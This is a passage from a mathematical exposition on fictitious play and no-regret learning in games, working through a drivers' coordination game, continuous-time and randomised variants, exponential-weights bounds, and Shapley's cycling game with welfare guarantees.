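After every mismatch, *d*₂ still equals −*d*₁, so the drivers always switch in the same round and never match. Driver 1 ends up keeping left in about 41% of rounds and driver 2 in about 59%. These are the mixed equilibrium frequencies, so beliefs converge again. Each driver's average regret tends to √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.59, and welfare is zero.

The game has an exact potential. Start with driver 1 on the left and driver 2 on the right.

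1. Driver 2 moves to the left and gains √2.
2. Driver 1 moves to the right and loses 1.
3. Driver 2 moves back to the right and gains 1.
4. Driver 1 moves back to the left and loses √2.

The total is zero, as Yildiz's test requires. If we set Φ to 0 at the starting combination, it is √2 when both drivers are on the left or both are on the right, and √2 − 1 when driver 1 is on the right and driver 2 is on the left.

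It is also (√2 − 1, √2 − 1)-smooth. The optimum is 1 + √2, and we can take *o* to be both drivers on the left. With λ = μ = √2 − 1, the right-hand side of the smoothness inequality is (√2 − 1)(1 + √2) = 1 after a mismatch and 0 after a match. The left-hand side is the sum of what each driver would get by driving on the left while the other driver's choice stays fixed.

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Left-hand side | Right-hand side |
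|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 + √2 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 0 |
| left | right | √2 | 1 |
| right | left | 1 | 1 |

The inequality holds in every row. Vanishing regret would therefore guarantee (√2 − 1)/√2, or about 29% of the optimum. (The direct argument gives about 49%, because each driver's best fixed action always earns at least 0.59.)

Both examples are nondegenerate potential games with two actions per player, so all the convergence theorems apply to them. Yet regret stays positive in both, so the survey is wrong to infer from the convergence of beliefs that regret vanishes in either potential games or two-strategy games. The examples also answer the survey's broader question for smooth games in general, because they show that fictitious play doesn't guarantee any positive share of the optimal welfare, even when beliefs converge. They don't answer it for auctions, which need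 an analysis with bidders and prices because a first-price auction doesn't have these payoffs.

### How special the starting beliefs are

Monderer and colleagues suggest a small change to avoid the failure. They write that if each player starts with an arbitrary belief that counts as one observation, regret vanishes for almost all starting beliefs.

This isn't true of the drivers' game. Suppose each driver starts with a total weight of 1 and believes with probability *b* that the other will keep left. That driver's number is then *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. If driver 1 thinks left more likely and driver 2 thinks right more likely, and neither is completely certain, then *d*₁ is between 0 and 1 and *d*₂ is between −1 and 0. One round of mismatch lowers *d*₁ by 1 and raises *d*₂ by 1, so both change sign. The next round reverses this, so the drivers mismatch forever.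 The same happens with their roles exchanged. If they draw their starting beliefs evenly from 0 to 1, they mismatch forever half the time.

Permanent mismatch is rarer when the starting weights are larger. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ have opposite signs, both move towards zero by 1 each round, and the drivers match as soon as one number crosses zero before the other. Leaving ties aside, they mismatch forever exactly when |*d*₁| and |*d*₂| have the same whole part. For example, 3.2 and −3.9 both cross zero after four rounds, but with 3.2 and −4.1, driver 1 crosses first and the drivers match on the right. If the total starting weight is a whole number *W* and the drivers draw their beliefs uniformly at random, the chance of permanent mismatch is 1/(2*W*), or 5% when *W* is 10.

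Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, claim that players whose payoffs and starting beliefs are rational numbers almost surely coordinate eventually if they break ties at random. Their argument depends on the players reaching a tie. If driver 1 starts by giving left a probability of 3/4 and driver 2 gives it 1/4, both beliefs are rational numbers, but play follows the cycle between 0.5 and −0.5 and never reaches a tie. The claim holds for the drivers' game when the starting weights are whole numbers, because *d*₁ and *d*₂ are then whole numbers and must pass through zero.

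Starting beliefs matter differently in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game. When driver 1 keeps left and driver 2 keeps right, *d*₁ falls by √2 and *d*₂ rises by √2. When driver 1 keeps right and driver 2 keeps left, *d*₁ rises by 1 and *d*₂ falls by 1. The sum *s* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ therefore stays constant as long as the drivers mismatch. If *s* is zero, *d*₁ and *d*₂ always have opposite signs, so the drivers never match. If *s* isn't zero, the drivers match as soon as *d*₁ lies between 0 and *s*, because *d*₂ then has the same sign as *d*₁.

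Placing *d*₁ on a circle with circumference 1 + √2 shows why this must happen. Going down by √2 and going up by 1 lead to the same point on this circle, so every mismatch moves *d*₁ the same distance around it. That distance is an irrational fraction of the circumference, so repeated mismatches would eventually move *d*₁ into every arc, however short, including the one between 0 and *s*. Once *d*₁ lands there, both drivers choose the same side, and they keep choosing it because each match gives them another reason to repeat it.

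Take *d*₁ = 0.7 and *d*₂ = −0.6, so that *s* = 0.1. Over the next nine rounds, *d*₁ moves through −0.71, 0.29, −1.13, −0.13, 0.87, −0.54, 0.46, −0.96 and 0.04. The last value lies between 0 and 0.1, and *d*₂ is 0.06. Both drivers keep left from round 10 on. When |*s*| is smaller, the target arc is shorter and the wait is longer, on the order of 2.4/|*s*| rounds. If *s* is 0.01, the wait can last a few hundred rounds.

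In this game, permanent mismatch requires *s* to be exactly zero, which almost never happens when starting beliefs are drawn at random. But *s* is zero whenever play starts without weights and the first actions differ, since the numbers are then √2 and −√2, or 1 and −1. It is also zero if driver 2's starting weights mirror driver 1's. Someone with no reason to favour either side or either player would choose these starts.

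Irrational payoffs thus make the failure rarer. Fudenberg and Kreps use a game with the same structure but payoffs of 1 and 2. They start both players with the same irrational pair of weights, so ties never occur and payoffs are zero in every round. In their game, the sum *s* (after relabelling one player's actions) is also constant during a mismatch, but the steps are whole numbers and the circle has circumference 3, so the players visit only three points. If *s* is 0.1, for example, they miss the target arc forever from 90% of starting points. As in the drivers' game, permanent mismatch occurs from an open set of starting beliefs, so small enough changes to the beliefs don't end it.

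### How special the payoffs are

Small changes to the payoffs usually lead the players to coordinate. Sela and Herreiner prove that two fictitious players almost surely end up coordinating in almost every coordination game with two actions each and zero payoffs for a mismatch. If the players mismatch forever, driver 1 keeps left exactly as often as driver 2 keeps right. Beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium, so driver 1's probability of keeping left in that equilibrium must equal driver 2's probability of keeping right. This happens only if the ratio of driver 1's payoff from matching on the left to the payoff from matching on the right is the reciprocal of the same ratio for driver 2.

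The ratio is 1 for both players in the drivers' game, 1/√2 for both in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game, and 2 for both in Fudenberg and Kreps's. The players must therefore both be indifferent between the two sides, or prefer opposite sides to exactly the same degree. If both get 2 on the left and 1 on the right, the ratios are 2 and 1/2, and the players eventually match.

Fudenberg and Kreps had already noted that their example was a coincidence of this sort. They also doubted that players would overlook such a regular pattern in practice, but conjectured that larger games might have similar patterns that persist when payoffs change slightly.

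Even a near coincidence can cause a long mismatch. Suppose driver 1 gets 1.001 instead of 1 for matching on the left, and the numbers again start at 0.5 and −0.5. Every two rounds of mismatch now raise *d*₁ by 0.001 and leave *d*₂ unchanged. After about 1,000 rounds, *d*₁ reaches 1, so one more "right" from driver 2 no longer makes driver 1 switch. Driver 2 moves to the left as usual, and they match. In general, an extra payoff of δ ends the mismatch after about 1/δ rounds. Average regret then vanishes, but in this example both drivers earn nothing for the first thousand rounds.

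The failure depends less on the exact payoffs when players have short memories. Sela and Herreiner also consider players who base their beliefs on only the last *k* rounds. If *k* is 1, each player best-responds to the other's last action, so after one mismatch they swap actions forever in any coordination game. With *k* = 3, suppose driver 1 gets 3 when both drive on the left and 1 when both drive on the right, and driver 2 gets 1 and 3. The drivers can then repeat a four-round cycle in which each spends three rounds on their preferred side and one on the other, but they never choose the same side in the same round. Small changes to these payoffs don't break the cycle.

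The order of moves also matters. Under Brown's original rule, driver 2 would see driver 1's latest move before choosing. If the numbers start at 0.5 and −0.5, driver 1 keeps left, which raises *d*₂ to 0.5, so driver 2 keeps left too and they match in the first round. In *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Berger proved that alternating play reaches a pure equilibrium and stays there in every nondegenerate potential game. When one player moves at a time, each switch raises the potential, and the simultaneous switches that keep the drivers from matching can't occur.

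## Continuous-time and randomised versions, whose regret does vanish

The two drivers never match because each reacts to the record one round too late, and both then switch completely in the same round. Players can avoid this if the rule is changed so that they respond continuously instead of once a round, or so that they randomise and a small change in the record changes their behaviour only slightly.

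### Play without rounds

In continuous-time fictitious play, players can change action at any moment, and each player's record is the share of time for which the others have taken each combination of actions. Play is arbitrary until some time *t*₁, after which every player always takes a best response to their record. If an opponent has used an action for a share *q* of the time, *q* rises at the rate (1 − *q*)/*t* while the opponent uses it and falls at the rate *q*/*t* otherwise. The record therefore changes continuously, and more slowly as time passes.

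Monderer and colleagues proved that regret vanishes under this rule in every game with finitely many actions. As before, *G*(*x*, *t*) is what the fixed action *x* would have earned by time *t*, and *M*(*t*) is the largest of these totals. Let *U*(*t*) be what the player actually earned by time *t*.

1. The totals *G*(*x*, *t*) change continuously, so *M*(*t*) does too.
2. While the player uses *x*, that action has the largest total, so *M*(*t*) = *G*(*x*, *t*). *M* and *U* then rise at the same rate, which is the payoff of *x* against whatever the others are doing at that moment.
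3. When the player switches from *x* to *y*, both actions have the largest total, so the switch costs nothing.
4. Total regret, *M*(*t*) − *U*(*t*), therefore keeps the value *C* that it had at time *t*₁, and average regret is *C*/*t*.

*C* is at most *D* × *t*₁, where *D* is again the range of the player's payoffs. Once play has lasted 100 times as long as the arbitrary phase, average regret is at most *D*/100. Average regret can be negative, but it still tends to zero.

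Monderer and colleagues require each player to play a single action at a time and to switch only finitely many times in any finite period. In many games, no such path exists from some starting points. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk therefore also let players mix between tied actions, which guarantees a solution from every starting point in two-player games. They prove the same result in this setting. If time is measured by *s* = ln *t*, average regret *v* satisfies d*v*/d*s* = −*v*, so it shrinks like e^(−*s*) = 1/*t*.

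The proof assumes nothing about how the opponents choose their actions. An opponent who predicts the matcher's coin can win every time when play is in separate rounds, but not in continuous time. While the opponent has shown heads for longer than tails, the matcher shows heads. The opponent can then win by showing tails, but only until the total times for heads and tails are equal. The opponent can keep them equal only by mixing evenly, and the matcher then wins half the time.

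The result also holds when players give some periods more weight than others. Monderer and colleagues show that regret, measured with the same weights, vanishes if each moment has a fixed weight and the total weight grows without limit. Regret can persist if players drop old observations altogether. In their matching pennies example, both players look back only to the start of the previous unit of time, and each keeps expecting to win while the actual average swings up and down.

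### What separate rounds break

Total regret against an action doesn't change while the player uses that action, so average regret against it shrinks towards zero. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that in continuous time the action in use always has the highest regret, so the highest regret shrinks as well. When play happens in separate rounds, another action may overtake the best one during a round, and the player's regret then depends on that other action.

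In the drivers' game, left is ahead by 0.5 for driver 1 at the start of a round and behind by 0.5 at the end. In continuous time, driver 1 would reach the tie halfway through the round and could respond then.

Making the rounds shorter doesn't make regret vanish. Suppose a round lasts 1/101 of a unit of time and a match gives a payoff of 1/101. Starting from 0.5 and −0.5, the drivers mismatch for 51 rounds, after which both numbers have crossed zero by half a step. From then on both drivers switch every round and never match, so their average regret per unit of time still tends to 1/2. Each switch adds about a hundredth as much regret as before, but the drivers switch about a hundred times as often.

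### Welfare in continuous time

Since regret vanishes, the welfare guarantee holds for continuous-time fictitious play in every smooth game with finitely many actions. If *C*ᵢ is player *i*'s constant total regret, average welfare up to time *t* is at least

[λ/(1 + μ)]·*W*(*o*) − [1/(1 + μ)]·Σᵢ *C*ᵢ/*t*.

In a smooth auction with a finite list of possible bids, the guarantee is λ/μ, with an error that also shrinks like 1/*t*.

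In continuous time, the two drivers start from 0.5 and −0.5 and mismatch for half a unit of time, until both numbers reach zero together. They can't keep mismatching after that, because if driver 1 kept left and driver 2 kept right, left would at once stop being a best response for driver 1. Either they start to match and then stay matched, or they mix evenly and match half the time for as long as they mix. Welfare from that point on is at least half the optimum, whereas in separate rounds it is zero.

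Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, express the result in terms of equilibrium. In every two-player game, the joint record of continuous-time play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. They note that Monderer and colleagues' theorem already implied this, although they had not found it stated anywhere.

With three or more players, the guarantee requires joint beliefs, as the switching bound did. If two opponents always take the same action as each other, a player with independent beliefs can still keep choosing M, which gives a payoff only when the opponents' actions differ. That player then has lasting regret.

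Joint beliefs also make it harder to prove that a continuous solution exists, because the standard theorems don't apply. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk suggest building a solution piece by piece. The players follow a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to their current best responses until a new action becomes a best response, then repeat the step.

### Randomising a little

Perturbed fictitious play keeps separate rounds but replaces the exact best response with a random choice. In the most common version, a player takes action *x* with probability

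*p*(*x*) = exp(β·*g*(*x*)) / Σ exp(β·*g*(*y*)),

where *g*(*x*) is the average payoff that *x* would have earned against the record and the sum runs over all the player's actions *y*. If β is zero, the player chooses evenly among all actions, and as β grows, the choice approaches a best response. For example, if two actions have averages of 0.51 and 0.50 and β is 100, the player takes the better one 73% of the time.

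These probabilities maximise the player's expected payoff plus 1/β times the entropy, −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*), which measures how evenly the player spreads probability across the actions. With *n* actions, the entropy is at most ln *n*, so randomising lowers the expected payoff by at most (ln *n*)/β. With ten actions and β = 230, this bound is about 0.01.

In return, the player's behaviour changes gradually. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one more round changes each average by at most about 1/*t*, and so changes the probabilities by an amount of order β/*t*. When *t* is much larger than β, the probabilities before and after a round are nearly the same, so reacting one round late adds very little regret.

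Fudenberg and Levine proved in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* that a player can keep long-run average regret below any chosen positive level, whatever the opponents do, by fixing β at a high enough value. Regret may not vanish, because a player with a fixed β keeps giving up some payoff.

In the drivers' game, two perturbed players draw their sides independently, so they sometimes match even if their records are mirror images. By the same argument as before, a driver with little regret must also earn at least close to 1/2 a round. But randomising doesn't correct a player's belief that the opponents act independently, so a player who overestimates how often they differ will still take M in most rounds.

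### How many rounds it takes

For regret to vanish, β has to grow. Computer scientists usually describe the rule in terms of total payoffs. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by exp(ε × the payoff that action would have earned), then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains that this algorithm ("exponential weights" or "Hedge") is the same as perturbed fictitious play. It corresponds to β = ε*t* in the formula above.

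Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, state a bound with explicit constants for players who want to minimise costs between 0 and 1. Let *L* be the player's expected total cost over *T* rounds and *L*\* the total cost of the best fixed action. Then

(1 − ε)·*L* ≤ *L*\* + (ln *n*)/ε.

Since *L* is at most *T*, total regret *L* − *L*\* is at most ε*T* + (ln *n*)/ε, and average regret is at most

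ε + (ln *n*)/(ε*T*).

The same bound holds for payoffs between 0 and 1, because we can treat one minus the payoff as a cost. The first term comes from reacting late, and it grows with ε because a larger ε makes the probabilities change more from round to round. The second term comes from randomising. The sum is smallest at ε = √(ln *n*/*T*), where it equals 2√(ln *n*/*T*).

With ten actions, ln *n* is about 2.303, so with ε = 0.005 the bound falls below 0.01 when *T* exceeds 4 × 2.303/0.0001, or about 92,100 rounds. Increasing the number of actions to 100 only doubles the number of rounds needed, while lowering the target to 0.005 quadruples it. A standard refinement replaces the first term with ε/8, which reduces the requirement for ten actions and a target of 0.01 to about 11,500 rounds.

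A player who doesn't know how long the game will last can let β grow like √*t*. Average regret then falls in proportion to √(ln *n*/*T*) against any opponents, and Roughgarden notes that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a coin toss decided each action's payoff in every round, no player could expect to do better than average, but the luckiest action would beat that average by order √(*T* ln *n*) over *T* rounds.

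### Noise that fades

Faure and Benaïm proved that regret vanishes against all opponents if β tends to infinity but stays below *t*^ν for some ν less than 1. In the long run, such a player behaves almost like an ordinary fictitious player, because whenever one action stays ahead by a fixed margin in average payoff, the probability of playing it tends to one.

If β grows in proportion to *t*, regret can persist. Faure and Benaïm return to the matcher whose opponent alternates between heads and tails. In the matcher's record, tails leads by 1/3 before every odd round and heads leads by 2/3 before every even round. If β = *t*, the matcher's probabilities depend on these total leads, which never shrink. The matcher therefore wins 1/(1 + e^(1/3)) ≈ 42% of the odd rounds and 1/(1 + e^(2/3)) ≈ 34% of the even ones. Always showing heads would have won half of all rounds, so average regret tends to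 about 0.12. If β = √*t*, the same leads affect the matcher's choice less and less, so it approaches a fair coin toss and regret vanishes.

### Variants for zero-sum games

Some recent variants keep exact best responses but change the record of past play that players respond to. Optimistic fictitious play counts the latest round twice. *Optimism Without Regularization* proves that, under any tie-breaking rule, this keeps the players' combined total regret below a constant in zero-sum games with two actions per player and a unique equilibrium in which both players mix.

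Counting the latest round twice amounts to predicting that it will happen again, so each player best-responds to a forecast of the record after the coming round. If the same actions are best responses to both the forecast and the record that results, combined regret can't rise in that round. In simulations with 15 actions per player, combined regret also seemed to stay constant over 10,000 rounds, but there is no proof for games of that size. If players take turns instead, regret in matching pennies grows at least as fast as √*T* from nearly all starting points.

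Optimism doesn't help the two drivers. If they start at 0.5 and −0.5, the first mismatch changes their numbers to −0.5 and 0.5, and counting it twice makes them −1.5 and 1.5. Both drivers switch sides, mismatch again, and repeat this forever. The same happens under any deterministic rule that treats the two drivers alike and the two sides alike, because drivers with mirror-image records then always make opposite choices. The constant bound therefore can't extend to all potential games.

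*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* proposes "almost greedy" fictitious play. Ordinary fictitious play gives the latest actions a weight of 1/(*t* + 1) in the average strategies. The almost greedy version instead chooses the weight η, between a small minimum δ and 1, that minimises the duality gap. If both players' actions are still best responses after the update, the gap is multiplied by 1 − η. The paper proves that the gap falls like 1/*T* in every two-player zero-sum game, with a constant that depends on the game. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* constructs games which show that, for ordinary fictitious play, no rate 1/*T*^*c* with a fixed *c* > 0 holds in every such game.

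Without the minimum δ, the procedure can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best first update gives rock a weight of 1/3 and paper 2/3. Paper and scissors are then tied as best responses, and if the tie-breaking rule selects paper, the best weight for the next update is zero. In the reported experiment, the algorithm got past this point only because of rounding errors.

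The almost greedy version is a method for solving games. Independent players couldn't follow it, because choosing η requires knowing both players' average strategies. The gap is computed for weighted averages of actions, so it doesn't measure regret over equally weighted rounds.

### Faster welfare guarantees in smooth games

Exponential weights belongs to a family of "regularised" learning rules, in which a player maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. These rules can reach the welfare guarantee much faster than their worst-case regret bounds suggest. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) proved in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* that if every player uses an optimistic rule of this kind, average welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum minus an error of order 1/*T*.

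Their argument has three steps.

1. A player's total regret is at most a constant, plus a multiple of the squared changes in that player's payoffs from round to round, minus a multiple of the squared changes in the player's own strategy.
2. In a fixed game, a player's payoffs change only because other players change their strategies.
3. Add the bounds over all players. If everyone adjusts slowly enough, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, and only the constants remain.

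With *N* players and the entropy penalty, combined total regret is at most 2*N*(*N* − 1) ln *n*. For two players with ten actions each, this bound is about 9.2 however long they play, so combined average regret falls below 0.01 after about 920 rounds. The welfare bound depends only on the sum of the regrets, so it doesn't require a separate bound on each player's regret.

The result requires every player to use such a rule and to see what each action would have earned on average against the others' mixed strategies. Real players usually see only the actions the others took. Foster and colleagues removed this requirement, and their result also covers ordinary exponential weights. They compare each player with a slightly weaker benchmark than the best fixed action. This lowers the welfare guarantee by an arbitrarily small amount but keeps the error of order 1/*T*. In congestion games, for example,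 setting ε to 0.01 raises the upper bound on average cost from 2.5 to about 2.54 times the minimum.

A bound on combined regret does not by itself limit each player's regret, because one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret. For individual players, Syrgkanis and colleagues could show only that total regret grows no faster than *T*^(1/4). Soleymani and Piliouras improved this to a constant in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026). If all *N* players use their rule in a game with *n* actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's total regret never exceeds 96√*N*·(2 + ln *n*). For two players with ten actions each, the limit is about 584, which guarantees an average regret below 0.01 after about 58,400 rounds. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026)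 proved constant bounds at about the same time, but with forecasts that become more complicated as the number of players grows.

### What the repair costs

The randomised rules don't play exact best responses. With ε = 0.005, an action that trails the leader by 10 points in total payoff is 95% as likely to be chosen as the leader, while a fictitious player would never choose it. Exponential weights also gives every listed action a positive probability, so a bidder who uses it will sometimes bid above their value unless such bids are left off the list. The 81% guarantee for first-price auctions therefore doesn't apply automatically.

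Fudenberg and Levine prove in *Conditional Universal Consistency* that for any learning rule there is a randomised variation on fictitious play whose payoff is lower by at most a small amount chosen in advance. This holds against any opponents, and however much the player discounts future payoffs.

A no-regret rule can differ from fictitious play more in behaviour than in payoff. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a game in which Row can take a sure payoff of about 0.59, which equals the best of Row's other payoffs only when Column's frequencies exactly equal a certain irrational value. Column's frequencies approach this value but never reach it, so a fictitious player never takes the sure payoff after the first round. A player with a no-regret rule might take it in a positive share of rounds, because it is always nearly as good as the best response.

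When play takes place in separate rounds, only a randomising rule can guarantee vanishing regret against all opponents, so a rule with this guarantee must give up definite best responses. Perturbed fictitious play with a suitably growing β is a no-regret algorithm, so the general theorem gives it the welfare guarantee. Continuous-time fictitious play keeps exact best responses, but bidders in repeated sealed-bid auctions act in separate rounds. Answering the survey's question about the original rule therefore still requires an argument that uses the payoffs of auctions.

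## Games in which beliefs cycle forever

In the drivers' game, the players can earn nothing even though their beliefs converge. Regret can vanish in Shapley's game of 1964, and the players can earn as much as the game allows, without their beliefs converging.

### The cycle in Shapley's game

Row and Column each have three actions. In the form that Monderer and colleagues use, six of the nine combinations give one player *x* and the other *y*, where *x* > *y* > 0, and the remaining three give both players nothing. For *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first.

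| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both players want to stay off the diagonal, but they compete over who gets the payoff of 2. Shapley thought fictitious play could fail to converge only in games with "elements of both coordination and competition".

Suppose the players start with row 1 and column 2, without starting weights, and repeat their last action whenever they face a tie. Row gets 2 and can't do better. Column gets 1 but would get 2 from column 3, so moves there. Row now gets 1 but would get 2 from row 2, and so on.

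| Rounds | Length of run | Row plays | Column plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | row 1 | column 2 | 2, 1 |
| 2–4 | 3 | row 1 | column 3 | 1, 2 |
| 5–13 | 9 | row 2 | column 3 | 2, 1 |
| 14–37 | 24 | row 2 | column 1 | 1, 2 |
| 38–100 | 63 | row 3 | column 1 | 2, 1 |
| 101–262 | 162 | row 3 | column 2 | 1, 2 |
| 263–676 | 414 | row 1 | column 2 | 2, 1 |
| 677–1,732 | 1,056 | row 1 | column 3 | 1, 2 |

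Play never leaves these six combinations, whatever the tie-breaking rule. An action can overtake the current one only if it would have earned more in the round just played. In each of the six combinations, one player gets 2, and the other has exactly one better action, which leads to the next combination in the cycle.

Rounds 38 to 100 show why the runs lengthen. The column player gets 1 from column 1 and would get 2 from column 2, so column 2 catches up by 1 a round. In the previous 24 rounds, column 1 earned 2 and column 2 would have earned nothing, so column 1's lead grew by 2 a round. Each run must therefore last at least twice as long as the one before. Shapley proved this for a whole class of games. If a player's payoffs against some action of the opponent are *a* > *b* > *c*, and these three numbers are the same throughout the game, each run is at least (*a* − *c*)/(*a* − *b*) times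 as long as the last.

The true factor is larger than 2, because the leading action also carries over a lead from earlier runs. Each run's length is roughly twice that of the previous run, plus the lengths of the two runs before that, so the factor tends to about 2.55. Each run makes up about 61% of all play by the time it ends, so the frequencies can't settle. Row plays row 1 in under 2% of the first 262 rounds but in 85% of the first 1,732.

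Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran a relabelled version of this game for much longer. After 100,000 rounds, one player had used the three actions 31%, 60% and 9% of the time. After a million rounds, the shares were 39%, 6% and 55%.

Regret still vanishes by the switching bound, because the number of switches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. After 1,732 rounds, each player has switched four times, counting a switch due in the next round. Each switch came when the old action trailed by 1, so each player's total regret is 4, or about 0.002 per round.

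### A short proof that beliefs don't converge

Monderer and colleagues found a proof that doesn't use the lengths of the runs. It assumes that play starts on one of the six combinations with a nonzero payoff.

1. The game has only one equilibrium, in which each player uses every action a third of the time and gets (*x* + *y*)/3 on average. If the frequencies converged, they would converge to this equilibrium, and the payoff each player expects in the next round would tend to (*x* + *y*)/3.
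2. A fictitious player always expects at least as much as they have averaged so far. In the long run, then, neither player's average could stay above (*x* + *y*)/3, and the two averages together couldn't stay above 2(*x* + *y*)/3.
3. On the cycle, however, the payoffs add up to *x* + *y* in every round, so the averages do too.

If the players' beliefs converged when *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, they would average at most 2 between them. They get 3, so their beliefs do not converge.

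### How robust the cycle is

A small change in the payoffs usually eliminates the endless mismatch in the drivers' game. Shapley's cycle persists under small changes because his argument relies on inequalities between payoffs, not their exact values. His argument also covers alternating moves and continuous time, so Brown's original order of moves wouldn't stop the cycle.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, generalise this to any number of players. They use a graph with an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player would gain by making that change. A cycle with no arrow leading out of it is stable in continuous time, whatever the sizes of the gains. Shapley's six combinations form such a cycle, since any other move from them leads to the diagonal, where both players get nothing. For cycles with arrows leading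 out, the paper gives an efficient stability test that uses the sizes of the gains.

When continuous-time play follows a stable cycle of four combinations, as in matching pennies, the frequencies still converge to an equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou credit Krishna and Sjöström with showing that longer cycles prevent convergence in two-player games that have an equilibrium using every action.

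Competition may not be necessary either, despite Shapley's remark. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give coordination games in which fictitious play fails to converge. Players in these games do coordinate if they gradually forget old rounds and occasionally act at random.

*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies cycles like Shapley's when players give recent rounds more weight and randomise slightly. Their beliefs keep cycling, but the cycle no longer slows down, so the long-run frequencies of play can converge. In one version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, these frequencies are close to 29%, 34% and 37%, while the equilibrium frequencies are 28%, 31% and 41%. An observer who looked only at averages could easily mistake the cycle for equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues think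 this explains why average prices in some laboratory markets matched the mixed equilibrium although prices moved in cycles.

### Welfare on the cycle and at equilibrium

The maximum total welfare in Shapley's game is 3, and the players reach it in every round of the cycle. If they drew their actions independently from the equilibrium strategies, they would land on the diagonal a third of the time, and expected welfare would be 2. Failing to converge doesn't hurt either player, since each player's average payoff swings between about 1.28 and 1.72 in the long run, compared with 1 at equilibrium.

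The smoothness guarantee is much lower than either figure. Let *o* be row 1 and column 2, so that *W*(*o*) = 3, and let λ = μ = 1/3. The right-hand side of the smoothness inequality is 1 − *W*(*a*)/3, which is 0 on the six combinations with positive payoffs and 1 on the diagonal. The left-hand side can't be negative, so only the diagonal needs checking.

| Current combination | Row's payoff from row 1 | Column's payoff from column 2 | Sum |
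|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 3, column 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The game is therefore (1/3, 1/3)-smooth, which guarantees (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4 of the optimum, or 0.75 per round. No other λ and μ give a higher guarantee with these deviations, because λ can be at most 1/3 and μ must be at least λ. The first condition follows from the first line of the table. The second follows from row 2 and column 1, where both deviations have payoff 0 and welfare is 3.

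As in the drivers' game, considering random deviations gives a better bound. A player who picks each action with probability 1/3 earns 1 on average whatever the opponent does, so some fixed action always earns at least 1 on average. If neither player has regret, their average total payoff is therefore at least 2, which is two thirds of the optimum. This bound is tight because the total payoff in equilibrium is exactly 2.

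A guarantee based only on vanishing regret cannot show that the cycle does better than the worst Nash equilibrium. Ligett and Piliouras point out in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* that players at an equilibrium have no regret, so the worst play without regret is never better than the worst equilibrium. Particular learning rules can still do better than every equilibrium.

### When beliefs do converge in the same game

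Ganzfried also tried 100,000 random starting beliefs, each with the weight of one observation. After 100,000 rounds, 33,403 of these runs had practically reached the equilibrium. Ganzfried therefore recommends trying several random starts to compute the equilibrium, although these starts are the worst possible ones for the players.

Suppose both players' starting beliefs lead them to choose their first action. Both get nothing. Against the first action, the third would have earned 2 and the second 1. The starting beliefs carry too little weight to offset this, so both players switch to their third action. They get nothing again and switch to their second action, then back to the first. Over these three rounds, each action would have earned a total of 3 against the opponent's play, so the actions compare as they did at the start and the sequence repeats forever.

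The players use each action a third of the time, so their beliefs converge to the equilibrium. But their actions always fall on the diagonal, where both earn 0, while any fixed action would have earned 1 a round. Average regret therefore tends to 1 for both players. The same happens from almost every start of this kind in which the players' first actions have the same number. By symmetry, the chance that the first actions have the same number is one in three, which matches Ganzfried's count.

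All the other starts lead to the cycle. So in this experiment, welfare is optimal when beliefs cycle and zero when they converge. Average welfare over the random starts is 2, the same as at equilibrium.

Without starting weights, two players who begin on the diagonal face a three-way tie after three rounds, and the tie-breaking rule determines whether they leave the diagonal. In Ganzfried's simulations with definite first actions, beliefs never converged.

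Viossat and Zapechelnyuk report that in continuous time almost all starting points lead to the cycle, though some symmetric ones lead to the equilibrium. Because regret vanishes in continuous time, players who reach the equilibrium average 1 each instead of 0. On the cycle, the frequencies approach a closed path with six corners. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) call this path a Shapley polygon in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*.

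### Larger gains from cycling

The gain over equilibrium can be far larger than in Shapley's game. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, studies three players in a ring who each choose heads or tails. A player gets 0 for matching the previous player in the ring, 1 for choosing heads when that player chooses tails, and *M* ≥ 1 for choosing tails when that player chooses heads.

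In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(*M* + 1), and total welfare is 3*M*/(*M* + 1), which is always below 3. The optimum is *M* + 1, and the players reach it whenever they do not all show the same side. Exactly one of them then matches the previous player, and the payoffs are *M*, 1 and 0 in some order. With *M* = 99, the optimum is 100 and equilibrium welfare is 2.97.

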